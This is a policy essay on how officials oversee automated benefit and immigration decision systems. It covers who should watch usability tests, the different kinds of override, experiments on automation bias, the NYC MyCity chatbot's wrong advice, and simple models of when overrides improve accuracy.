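The most common complaint is that watching takes up senior officials' time. An official who watches for two hours before each of ten launches a year spends 20 hours on it. A panel of four assessors who sit for four hours uses 16 hours on one assessment, and the Department for Education's *Service assessments* lists assessments at the end of alpha, when teams try out prototypes, and of private and public beta, when real users get access. Two hours is a modest amount of time to spend on a system that decides how much help people get. An official who signs off a hundred small changes a year would find it a lot to spend on each one, and she should save her hours for the systems that can do the most harm.

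A team that knows the official is coming can also stage the session. It might invite someone likely to do well, such as a retired librarian with a new laptop. Or it might test in unusually good conditions, as seems to have happened when one team tested requests for service records at a conference. Reports took three hours there instead of the usual several months, and the panel in *Request a service record* told the team to test in real conditions. To make staging harder, the agency can have researchers who don't report to the service owner choose the participants. The official can then pick sessions from the schedule at random and add at least one with somebody likely to struggle, such as a claimant who uses a screen reader. She will still miss people who would never try, because everyone she sees has agreed to take part.

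A few vivid cases may also outweigh the data. An official who has met Marsh may spend a month's budget on the washing question while an accuracy test shows that a coding error is shortchanging thousands of people. Or she may watch three people finish without trouble and relax, although so few sessions prove very little. The agency can show her the accuracy figures on the same day. It can also allow what she sees to delay the launch, but never accept smooth sessions as the reason for approving it. She may still be swayed by a vivid case, but this rule limits the damage to unnecessary delay, which makes people wait longer for a better service.

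Participants may feel pressure when the agency that pays their benefits is watching. Marsh might hurry or hide his confusion if a director sat behind him. A video link solves part of this problem. The researcher should still tell him that agency officials are watching and that nothing he does will affect his claim, because watching him secretly would be worse than watching him openly. The official should stay silent and not see his name. The researcher may feel more pressure than Marsh does, since she has to let him struggle for a minute while her boss's boss watches. If that spoils the sessions, the official should watch complete recordings instead, and would miss very little.

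Lastly, the official isn't independent. She may have promised a launch date, and so might blame a failure on the user's lack of practice. Watching won't make her impartial, so someone else should judge the test. The researcher records whether Marsh got what he needed, an outside assessor can check the recording, and the official has to sign a launch decision that lists the failures she saw. The British government's *Guide on Assurance for Agile Delivery of Digital Services* (2026) makes a similar point about project teams in general, that working closely with users provides some assurance but they still need external assurance.

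### Britain's test with the minister

Britain once required ministers to take part in testing government services. GDS's *Meeting the standard regardless of size* (2014) explains that from April 2014 all new or redesigned government services had to be assessed against a 26-point standard. GDS's *Shorter, but just as sweet* (2015) announced a cut to 18 points from June 2015. The last of the 18 points, in the *Digital by Default Service Standard*, read: "Test the service from beginning to end with the minister responsible for it." A transactional service that failed any point was not supposed to appear on GOV.UK.

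The wording seems to ask the minister to try the home-help form herself, whereas the argument above is for her to watch Marsh try it. A minister who tries the form will find out whether the pages load and whether the language is pompous. But she is unlikely to have mornings when she can't wash, and an adviser will be close by to explain what the question means. Ministers who try a service themselves could repeat the mistake at Veterans Affairs, where the form worked well for the people in charge.

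Assessors sometimes passed a team on this point before the minister had tried the service. GDS's *Driver examiner service beta assessment report* says a panel did so in November 2019 because the team had made arrangements with the minister, although events outside the team's control had delayed the test. In January 2021 another panel accepted a plan, and GDS's *Apply for a National Insurance number beta assessment report* told the team to show the outcome before its next assessment. Two reports are too few to show how common this was. In a third case, *Check if a vehicle is taxed or has an MOT*, the team said it was proud to be able to demonstrate the service to its minister, but a demonstration doesn't show whether the minister would get stuck, because the team operates the service.

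GDS had already replaced the standard for new projects by the time of those two later reports. GDS's *What’s happening with the service standard?* (2018) said it planned to merge some points and remove a couple so that assessors and teams had time to discuss new ones. It gave the duty to promote online use as an example and did not mention ministers. The 14-point version followed in May 2019. GDS's *Welcome to the updated Service Standard* (2019) said the new version would take effect at the end of June and stressed that local authorities and other public bodies could now use it.

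UKAuthority's *GDS streamlines service standards* called the omission of the ministerial test notable and attributed it to a wish to make the standard relevant beyond Whitehall. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because GDS could have kept the duty by borrowing wording that already existed for councils. LocalGov Digital's *Local Government Digital Service Standard* (2016) told them to test from beginning to end with the council member or senior manager responsible.

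The test survives in the detail of point 7, on agile working. The current *Service Standard* says that teams should test with the minister or relevant senior stakeholder "where appropriate and proportionate". A team can now drop the test by judging it disproportionate, but "senior stakeholder" still includes the official who signs off the launch, who has more reason than a minister to be there.

In July 2026 GDS said it wanted to move from a static, assessment-led model towards standards that organisations demonstrate every day, and to give leaders better visibility of how teams develop services. The work is at an early stage, and better visibility could mean either leaders regularly watching claimants use services or leaders getting another dashboard.

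### What American law requires and allows

US federal law also requires testing but does not specify who must watch. The 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act of 2018 requires agencies to design new or redesigned public websites and digital services around users' needs and to test them continually. A 2025 White House memo, M-25-21, also requires agencies to test high-impact AI before launch. The 2018 act does not require the person who approves a service to watch anybody use it.

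Agencies often blame the Paperwork Reduction Act for how little research they do with the public. The law generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people outside the federal government the same questions. Approval involves two public notice periods, of 60 and 30 days, and can take many months, which would be far too slow for a team that wants to test a form every two weeks.

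But an observed user test usually falls outside the requirement. The regulations exclude facts and opinions that an agency's employee or agent obtains by direct observation or in related unscripted conversation. The researcher can watch twelve people fill in the form and ask each about whatever went wrong. If she then gives all twelve the same questionnaire, the requirement applies, although the budget office has created faster routes for some customer feedback.

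It may still discourage watching, because officials believe it applies or don't want to risk finding out that it does. Pahlka gave the Senate an example of a similar mistaken belief. A team building software for GPS satellites could not remove a component that broke its system because people at every level thought Congress required it. Congress had asked only for high-level guidance on making systems work together. Officials first used the component as an illustration, then recommended it, and finally treated it as binding. An agency lawyer who vaguely remembers a rule about "ten people" can likewise stop a usability test, even though the regulations allow it.

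## What it means to overrule a wrong output

Rewriting the form after watching Edwin Marsh would not have removed Joan Pryor's dead husband from the other agency's record, so somebody would still have had to correct the result in her case. People use "overrule" for several acts that could do that and some that could not.

### An override and six acts that resemble it

In an override, a person with the authority to do so replaces the system's output in one case, before the decision takes effect. Six other acts are easy to confuse with it.

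| Act | Who could do it in Pryor's agency | When | For how many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The delegate | Before the decision takes effect | Pryor only |
| Disregarding advice | Any official whom a system advises | While making up their mind | Pryor only |
| Correcting the input data | The caseworker, or the other agency for its own record | At any time, but preferably before the calculation | Pryor only, though in every service that uses the record |
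| Escalating to a superior | The caseworker or the delegate | Before the decision | Pryor only, and only if the superior acts |
| Review | Another official, usually at Pryor's request | After the decision | Pryor only |
| Changing the rule | The service owner, or parliament if the rule is in a statute | At any time | Every later claimant |
| Stop power | Whoever the agency has named, such as its head | At any time | Everyone |

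A system that only advises leaves the official to make the decision. If a chatbot suggests mentioning bath rails to Pryor, the caseworker can ignore the suggestion and nobody will ask why. But the delegate's screen already has a class filled in as the decision, so she has to accept it or enter a different one.

Correcting the data would be a better remedy for part of Pryor's problem. If the delegate only replaces class 2 with class 4, the file still lists a husband, and next year's reassessment will start from the same mistake. But the caseworker may be able to change only his own agency's copy, which the next automatic update will overwrite. He can't truthfully correct the washing answer, because "no" would be as misleading as "yes". Until the service owner changes the form, that part of the problem needs an override.

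A review comes too late to prevent the loss. If it takes twelve weeks and then gives Pryor her nine hours, she has already gone without 72 hours of help. She also gets the review only if she asks for it. Yet an agency where nobody can override a result can still truthfully say that people can challenge every result.

Using the stop power is the bluntest of these acts, and the harm it does depends on what replaces the system. If the agency switches off the points calculation without enough staff to assess claims by hand, new claimants will wait for help that the system would have correctly given to most of them.

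### Four ways for an output to be wrong

Pryor's class is wrong because the input was false. The remedy is to correct the facts and rerun the calculation. The agency that keeps the household record should be the one to correct it.

Suppose instead that her facts are right, but the software gives a fall one point where the policy says three. The software is misapplying the rule to everyone who has fallen. An override would help Pryor but leave the fault in place for the next claimant. The service owner has to get the code corrected, then find the earlier claimants and reopen their awards, but she will know to do that only if somebody collects the overrides and complaints and looks for a pattern.

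Overruling a wrong output in one case may not lead anyone to fix the system that produced it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined how a Dutch municipality governs Avola, a rules engine that helps caseworkers determine who qualifies for welfare benefits. Complaints about a case went to the caseworker handling it. The municipality said in its impact assessment that it did not track error metrics, and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers found no proof of a hidden fault, but concluded that staff might be settling complaints one at a time, in which case nobody would see a systematic error or ask the developer to fix it.

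A rule can also work as intended and still give a result that doesn't fit the person. Suppose the points table covers washing, dressing and falls, but has no entry for a neighbour who cooks for Pryor and is about to move away. The delegate can override class 2 for that reason if the law leaves her some discretion, but if a statute fixes the hours for each class, only parliament can change them. There is a case for limiting her discretion, since fixed rules stop officials from giving more to claimants they like. A fair override needs a reason that the delegate would accept from anyone in the same position. When the same reason keeps coming up, the service owner should add it to the table.

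A prediction can turn out false without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose the agency uses a statistical model that places Pryor in a group of whom 90% manage on three hours a week. In the spring she has a stroke and needs nine. The 90% figure means that ten people in every hundred will need more than three hours, so the model may be working perfectly, and no official could have overridden it because of a stroke that hadn't happened yet. Pryor needs a quick reassessment. The service owner has to count how many people in the group turn out to need more than three hours. If thirty in a hundred do, the model is inaccurate and she should have it retrained or withdrawn. An official can sensibly override a prediction in advance when she knows something about the person that the model doesn't use, such as the neighbour's plans.

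A single error by a language model can cause two problems. If an AI summary includes an invented line about Pryor's washing, it misstates the telephone call and also puts false information into the points system. The caseworker can catch the error from memory, but the delegate can't, because they weren't on the call.

### What an official needs in order to override

The delegate in Pryor's agency has the legal authority to grant nine hours. She also needs the facts behind the class and enough of Pryor's own account to see that the two don't match. She needs the competence to tell a wrong class from a merely surprising one, and the time to look. Using the power must not put her at a disadvantage, such as a missed target, a tedious form or the loss of her manager's goodwill.

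In some fields, the law requires officials to consider the underlying evidence. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, describes a legal opinion on the Home Office's AI tools for asylum cases. According to the opinion, caseworkers must consider all the relevant evidence, including the applicant's testimony. An official who reads only a summary can't be sure they have considered all of it.

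One person has to meet all of these conditions. The caseworker had the information but couldn't change the class, while the delegate could change it but never saw his notes. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) report that British officials and advisers told them about a similar gap in services for children with special educational needs. The researchers call it a "liability mismatch" between those who are formally responsible for overseeing AI and those who have the authority or ability to act.

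A delegate's ability to overrule wrong outputs depends heavily on time. Suppose the delegate has four hours for her forty claims. Approving a class takes her five minutes and overriding one takes twenty, because she has to read the notes and write down her reasons. Approving all forty would take 200 of her 240 minutes, and each override adds fifteen, so she has time for only two. If five of the forty classes are wrong and she spots them all, she has the legal authority to override all five, but she must still approve three wrong ones, stay late, or put off other people's claims.

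### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Requiring officials to explain an override discourages them from overruling the system as a favour or on a whim, and the explanations show the service owner which rules keep failing. But if agreement needs no explanation, a hurried official will find it quicker to agree.

In its public register of algorithms, the Dutch municipality stresses that caseworkers have the final say over Avola. A legal adviser from a civil-society organisation, who took part in the study by de Troya and colleagues, noted that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers make these decisions. The adviser suggested that they may be short of time and may have to justify each disagreement in a report, which quality-assurance staff then check. This was speculation, and none of the study's eight participants, who came from the municipality, its ombudsman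 and civil society, was a caseworker. Still, the adviser had found a real weakness in the register, because the public can't learn from it whether caseworkers are free to disagree with Avola.

In the same study, an ombudsman's researcher raised the possibility of outdated data, which was the fault in Pryor's file. The study's researchers add that caseworkers may be slow to suspect outdated data, because a system that "implements the law" seems immune to the data problems of statistical models.

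The evidence of unequal effort is firmer at the UK Home Office, which uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about a migrant's case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. According to the training materials, the recommendations cover subjects including bail conditions and deportations. False input is a known danger here too, since the group refers to thousands of cases in which records gave the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

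The Home Office describes IPIC differently in a document from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. It says the tool applies business rules, involves no training or profiling, and "is not an automated decision-making tool". Staff consider each recommendation, and there are no targets for how many they accept or reject.

Strictly, rejecting an IPIC recommendation is closer to disregarding advice than to overriding it, because the official doesn't have to put another action in its place. But officials can't just ignore a recommendation. Accepting it means that the immigration action is appropriate, and an official who thinks it isn't has the extra work of explaining why. Officials have no targets for accepting recommendations, which removes one possible penalty for rejecting them. Explanations still take time, though, so a target for clearing cases could have much the same effect as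 a target for accepting recommendations.

These rules show that the design favours acceptance, but not how often officials accept a recommendation they should have rejected. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the regulator in August 2025, challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' data. Lawyers for some of the people affected told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. When that happens, a court or an ombudsman will struggle to tell whether the official thought about the recommendation before accepting it.

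An agency could ask officials for a sentence of explanation whether they agree or disagree with the system. Officials would soon paste the same sentence under every agreement, so the people who check disagreements would also have to check a sample of agreements. The agency could instead require reasons for whichever result leaves the person worse off, regardless of what the system proposed. The home-help delegate would then have to explain an award of three hours but could grant nine without giving a reason. That protects claimants, but it also makes higher awards easier to grant, so an agency with a fixed budget would have to check for awards that are too high.

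### The social worker who read the summary

In the summer of 2025, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 people, one of whom described a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". The participant said the person being assessed might not have got the right care plan if the social worker hadn't read it.

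She seems to have met all the conditions for an override. She needed nobody's permission to correct a summary she had requested herself. She evidently knew what the assessment should say, had the skill to see that the difference mattered, and took the time to read. A colleague who later read only the summary would not have known what the assessment should say, whatever her authority or experience.

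The participant told the story second-hand, and one near miss can't show how common such errors are. Interviews are also a poor way to find errors that nobody caught, because participants can't report what they don't know about.

Time is probably the easiest to lose of the conditions that protected this person. A summary saves the social worker from writing one, but to check it properly she has to go back to the assessment. If a council fills all the time saved with more cases, she loses the minutes in which she caught the mistake. Lyu and colleagues found that councils usually express the benefits of AI as hours saved. They rarely discuss error rates or rework, and they give little attention to near misses.

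### A chatbot with no official in between

When a business owner asked New York City's MyCity chatbot a question, the answer went directly to her, so no official could override it before she saw it.

The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) exposed the wrong advice about workers' tips in March 2024, about six months after the launch. The chatbot also wrongly said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online and promised to fix it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city made its warnings more prominent, calling the chatbot a beta product and telling users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice,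 it answered yes. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which had developed the chatbot, told Engadget (2024) that the site encouraged users to check answers against the links provided.

Those warnings made the business owner responsible for overruling the chatbot. She has the authority to do so because she decides what happens to the tips. But like a parent who asks GOV.UK Chat about childcare, she is badly placed to recognise a wrong answer, and she faces the consequences if she misses it.

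City officials could still change the system for everyone or stop it. At first they changed it, improving some answers and apparently narrowing the range of questions it would take. In March 2025 OTI widened its scope again to include general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the answers were still inconsistent. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. In OTI's own analysis of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, 23 received no answer.

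The two offices disagreed about how bad this was. OTI claimed more than 95% accuracy. The auditors objected that OTI had left some questions out of the total, and they calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 using all the questions asked. The offices also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated the chatbot 70 times, 50 of them with a thumbs down. That is 71% of the ratings but only about 2% of the questions, so each office could cite a figure that supported its view. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a user who believes a wrong answer may well give it a thumbs up. An agency that wants to be able to stop a system in practice should decide before launch which measure to use, who calculates it, and at what level someone has to switch the system off.

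In New York the mayor clearly had that power, since one mayor chose to keep the chatbot and the next to remove it. OTI could presumably have taken it down too. In favor of patience, OTI said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, and Adams's chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map that made mistakes before it improved. But a driver usually notices a wrong turn within minutes, whereas an employer who keeps workers' tips may learn of the mistake from a lawsuit. Users would also have lost fairly little if the chatbot had been taken down, because it drew on pages the city had already published.

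The chatbot stayed up for 22 months after the first report. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) recalls that he used it as a symbol of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. The city had removed it by 4 February, with a note that the "beta test has ended". The wrong answers had brought the chatbot to the mayor's attention, but he announced the shutdown as a way to save money.

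### What a written policy can supply

A written rule can create legal authority almost by itself. If the law permits departures from the assigned class, the agency head signs a delegation allowing them, and the service owner adds a field for entering a different class. A policy can also name the person who may stop the system. It can secure much of the information the delegate needs by requiring their screen to show the caseworker's notes and the household record. Once programmers have built that screen, it shows this information however busy the delegate is.

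Competence is harder to create through policy. A policy can require training, but someone has to provide it and release staff to attend. One of Lyu and colleagues' participants described an AI policy as long-winded, full of IT jargon and "buried somewhere". Another said that having a policy doesn't necessarily change what people do. Officials probably learn to recognise a wrong classification by working through examples, so managers have to set aside hours for practice cases with known errors.

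The time a delegate has for each claim depends on her workload. In the example of the delegate's afternoon, she could correct all five wrong classes if she had 33 claims instead of 40. A policy can specify the lower number, but the agency would then need about a fifth more delegate time to handle the same number of claims, or the queue would grow. Only management can fund the extra time or accept the longer queue.

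A policy can abolish the formal penalties for overriding, such as the extra form and the target that an override puts at risk, but a team leader can still ask every month why one delegate overrides so often. The team leader could ask just as often about wrong classes that delegates approved, but someone would first have to find them by rechecking a sample of approved claims, which also takes time.

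## Whether officials notice when the output is wrong

A delegate who overrides often may be rescuing claimants like Joan Pryor, or she may be spoiling awards that the system had got right. Whether her agency gains depends on four quantities:

- *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong
- *h*, the share of wrong outputs that officials override
- *c*, the share of those overrides that reach the right result
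- *f*, the share of right outputs that officials override into wrong ones

If officials approved everything, a share 1 − *e* of the decisions would be right. Their overrides add *e*·*h*·*c* to that share and take away (1 − *e*)·*f*. So overriding raises accuracy only if

*e*·*h*·*c* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose the home-help system classifies 1,000 claimants and gets 100 wrong. The delegates override half of the wrong classes and choose the right class in 80% of those cases, which corrects 40 claims. In the other ten, they replace one wrong class with another. They also override 3% of the 900 right classes, which introduces 27 errors. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91.3%. If they overrode 10% of the right classes, they would introduce 90 errors, and accuracy would fall to 85% even though they caught just as many of the system's mistakes. Their overrides raise accuracy only if they override fewer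 than about 4.4% of the right classes.

The inequality also means that officials must repair wrong outputs at a rate at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times the rate at which they spoil right ones. That factor is 9 when the system is wrong one time in ten and 99 when it is wrong one time in a hundred. The delegates in the example manage a factor of about 13, so they improve a system that is 90% accurate. If programmers raised its accuracy to 95% and the delegates kept the same repair and spoil rates, they would repair 20 claims in every 1,000 and spoil about 28, so the agency would do better without their overrides.

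### When a wrongful refusal costs more

So far every error has counted equally, but a woman who goes without help she needs is usually harmed more than an agency that pays for help someone could have managed without.

In a simpler programme, where the system recommends only a grant or a refusal, officials who reverse a wrong recommendation always reach the right result, so *c* drops out. In this example, a wrongful grant does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does five. The system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. Officials reverse 40 of the wrong refusals and, by mistake, 90 of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, but harm also falls, from 500 units (100 × 5) to 390 (60 × 5, plus 90). On these figures, officials could mistakenly reverse up to 22% of the right refusals before their overrides did more harm than good.

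When officials reverse grants, a few mistakes can undo the benefit. If the system recommends 1,000 grants, 100 of them wrong, and officials turn 40 of the wrong ones into refusals, they prevent 40 units of harm. Eight mistaken refusals, at five units each, would cancel that out. This difference between reversing grants and reversing refusals supports asking officials for reasons only when a result leaves the claimant worse off.

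The factor of five is a value judgement that data can't settle. It also depends on the budget. If the agency has a fixed number of hours to give away, each hour it grants wrongly may leave another claimant waiting, so the two kinds of error become closer in the harm they do.

### Experiments with advice that is wrong or unfair

*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong, lowers *h*. *Algorithm aversion*, the opposite tendency, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement, and it raises *f*. *Selective adherence* is following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs, for instance about an ethnic group, and it can make both *h* and *f* depend on who the claimant is.

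Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithms more than human experts, and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports their three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether they believed it came from an algorithm or an expert.

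The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but it is unclear how long that alertness lasts. On automation bias, they found only that people did not defer to a machine more than to a human expert. People may still have deferred too much to both.

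A good average can conceal selective adherence. Suppose home-help delegates suspect half the claimants of exaggerating. For the other half, they correct 60% of the wrong classes and change 1% of the right ones to wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 90% to 95.1%. For the claimants they distrust, they correct only 10% of the wrong classes and change 5% of the right ones to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86.5%. Overall accuracy still rises to 90.8%, so the agency can report that human oversight works.

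Dutch police officers showed a similar preference for advice they already agreed with. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations of the advice had no effect on their trust. Officers who judge advice this way would reject much bad advice if their intuitions are sound, but they would also reject advice that could have corrected a prejudice.

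The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back in a game. Professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed or repaid well.

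One group chose without help. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who chose alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to disfavour Italian applicants. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

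The professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following either AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The frequent disagreement did not protect anyone from the discriminatory advice, because the professionals didn't disagree in the right cases. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

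It is less clear that the professionals used the advice selectively. In Gaudeul and colleagues' regressions, people's stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with a fair AI, a generic AI or none. The paper's conclusion says people followed the generic AI more often when it favored the same kind of applicant they did. But people who prefer German applicants will often agree with an AI that also favors them, even if the AI hasn't changed how they choose.

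The participants were not deciding benefit claims, and only a few euros were at stake. But in follow-up interviews they wanted better guidance on when to override and complained that nobody told them afterwards whether a decision had been right, which are problems officials would recognise.

### Benefits caseworkers and a chatbot's mistakes

The trial by Gosciak and colleagues, in which some of the 125 Los Angeles caseworkers saw a mixture of right and wrong chatbot suggestions, more closely resembles work in a benefits office. It also provides figures for the inequality. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion and others saw a right one or none. The share who answered correctly after a wrong suggestion corresponds to *h*·*c*, and the share who answered wrongly after a right one corresponds to *f*. Together they give the chatbot error rate above which caseworkers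 would be more accurate if they sometimes disagreed with the chatbot than if they always copied it.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a right suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 33% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 48% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 71% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 59% |

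Even on the easy questions, the chatbot would have to be wrong a third of the time before caseworkers' disagreements did more good than harm. On the hard ones, caseworkers shown a wrong suggestion did worse than random guessing among four or five options. The break-even rates assume that caseworkers would disagree equally often with a good chatbot and a bad one. That seems true here because Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement as the chatbot's accuracy varied.

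The caseworkers could not tell how accurate the chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and those who had agreed more often in the past were more likely to agree again. Years of experience made little difference. Believing that the chatbot was accurate was the best predictor of a high score, since following it more often raised scores at almost every level of quality tested.

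The chatbot still helped caseworkers. Those who saw its suggestions answered about 70% of the whole test correctly, against 49% for those who saw none. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the average score by 8 percentage points. But when the chatbot was right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers scored only about 76%. Officials can therefore be much more accurate with a system than without it, yet less accurate than the system alone. An agency that hears only about the gain may wrongly credit it to human oversight.

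These figures probably understate what officials could do at work. The researchers asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other tools, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion had nothing to check it against. Only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. The questions were based on errors that agency staff make, and those staff have more SNAP training than nonprofit caseworkers who must cover many programmes. About 37% of participants also failed a demanding attention check, although results for the rest were in the same direction.

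### Errors in real offices

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and show some wrong scores, which accidentally created something close to an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores shown with the ones the tool should have displayed. They found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

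This is encouraging because staff noticed real errors during ordinary work. But De-Arteaga and colleagues compared each score with the correctly calculated score, not with whether the child was in danger. Screeners also need to do more than change wrong recommendations more often than right ones. If 5% of the scores were wrong, their overrides would raise accuracy only if they corrected wrong recommendations at over 19 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones.

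Evidence from Poland's job centres seems to suggest the opposite. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Critics blamed lack of time, fear of superiors and faith in the computer's objectivity. The clerks also typed in the answers that produced the profile, so they could in principle have changed the result by adjusting an answer, which would not count as an override.

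Both field cases predate the spread of language models in government and concern a score and a profile, which an official can at least compare with the person's circumstances. Gosciak and colleagues note that studies of people working with language models have rarely looked at experts in nonprofits or the public sector. Their own trial is more recent, but it took place outside daily work.

### Why officials do better in some settings than others

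Allegheny and Los Angeles most likely differed because Allegheny's call screeners had more information that didn't come from the system. A screener had spoken to the person making the report and could look at the family's records, so a low score after an alarming call would look wrong. A Los Angeles caseworker had only a short description of a client and whatever she remembered of the rules. In Pryor's agency, the caseworker resembles the screener because he heard the pause on the telephone, while the delegate sees only a class and a number of hours.

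Whether officials notice an error also depends on its type, because people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes when they would have made the same ones. The fault in Allegheny garbled facts that screeners could see for themselves. In Los Angeles, many of the wrong suggestions concerned rules that caseworkers were already likely to get wrong, as the control group's low scores suggest.

Years in the job had only a weak effect in Los Angeles. Perhaps experience improves judgement only when officials learn how earlier cases turned out. A delegate who approves class 2 for Pryor and never hears of her again learns nothing from the mistake. Even repeated use may not be enough. In an experiment that researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even though they had received an explanation of how the algorithm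 worked.

Differences in time pressure could make people perform better or worse in an experiment than in an office. Participants may pay little attention to a quiz, or they may take unusual care because they know researchers are watching, as seems to have happened in Colorado. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, asked eight unemployment-insurance adjudicators to write follow-up questions for 200 old claims. In alternate weeks, a language model suggested topics and drafted questions for them. The model made no clear difference to quality, and it saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily have been due to chance.

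The adjudicators' unaided work, however, was better than what the agency had originally sent out. Quality reviewers who didn't know where the questions came from preferred the adjudicators' questions in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have been more expert than average, that they had no backlog and could see all the facts on one screen, or that they may have taken more care because they were in a trial. Any of these would make officials look more careful in a trial than they are in their everyday work. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it provides no direct evidence about *h*.

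Fear of blame can lead officials either to accept an output or to question it. A child-welfare screener who wrongly dismisses a high score may be named in the newspaper, so she has a reason to follow high scores and distrust low ones. A Polish clerk who changed a profile would have had to defend the change, but nobody would have blamed him for leaving it alone. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Officials who believe their managers want lower spending may likewise question generous outputs and accept stingy ones.

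### What an override rate can and cannot tell

Agencies like to report how often officials override a system because the software can count it. Very different offices can have the same override rate, so a rate near zero doesn't necessarily mean that officials are rubber-stamping, or a higher one that they are exercising independent judgment. The rate is *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong outputs that officials change, and *f* is the share of right outputs that they change. In the table below, officials who override a wrong output choose the right result 80% of the time.

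| Office | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 3% | 7.7% | 91.3% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 8% | 7.7% | 83.2% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.5% | 90.4% |

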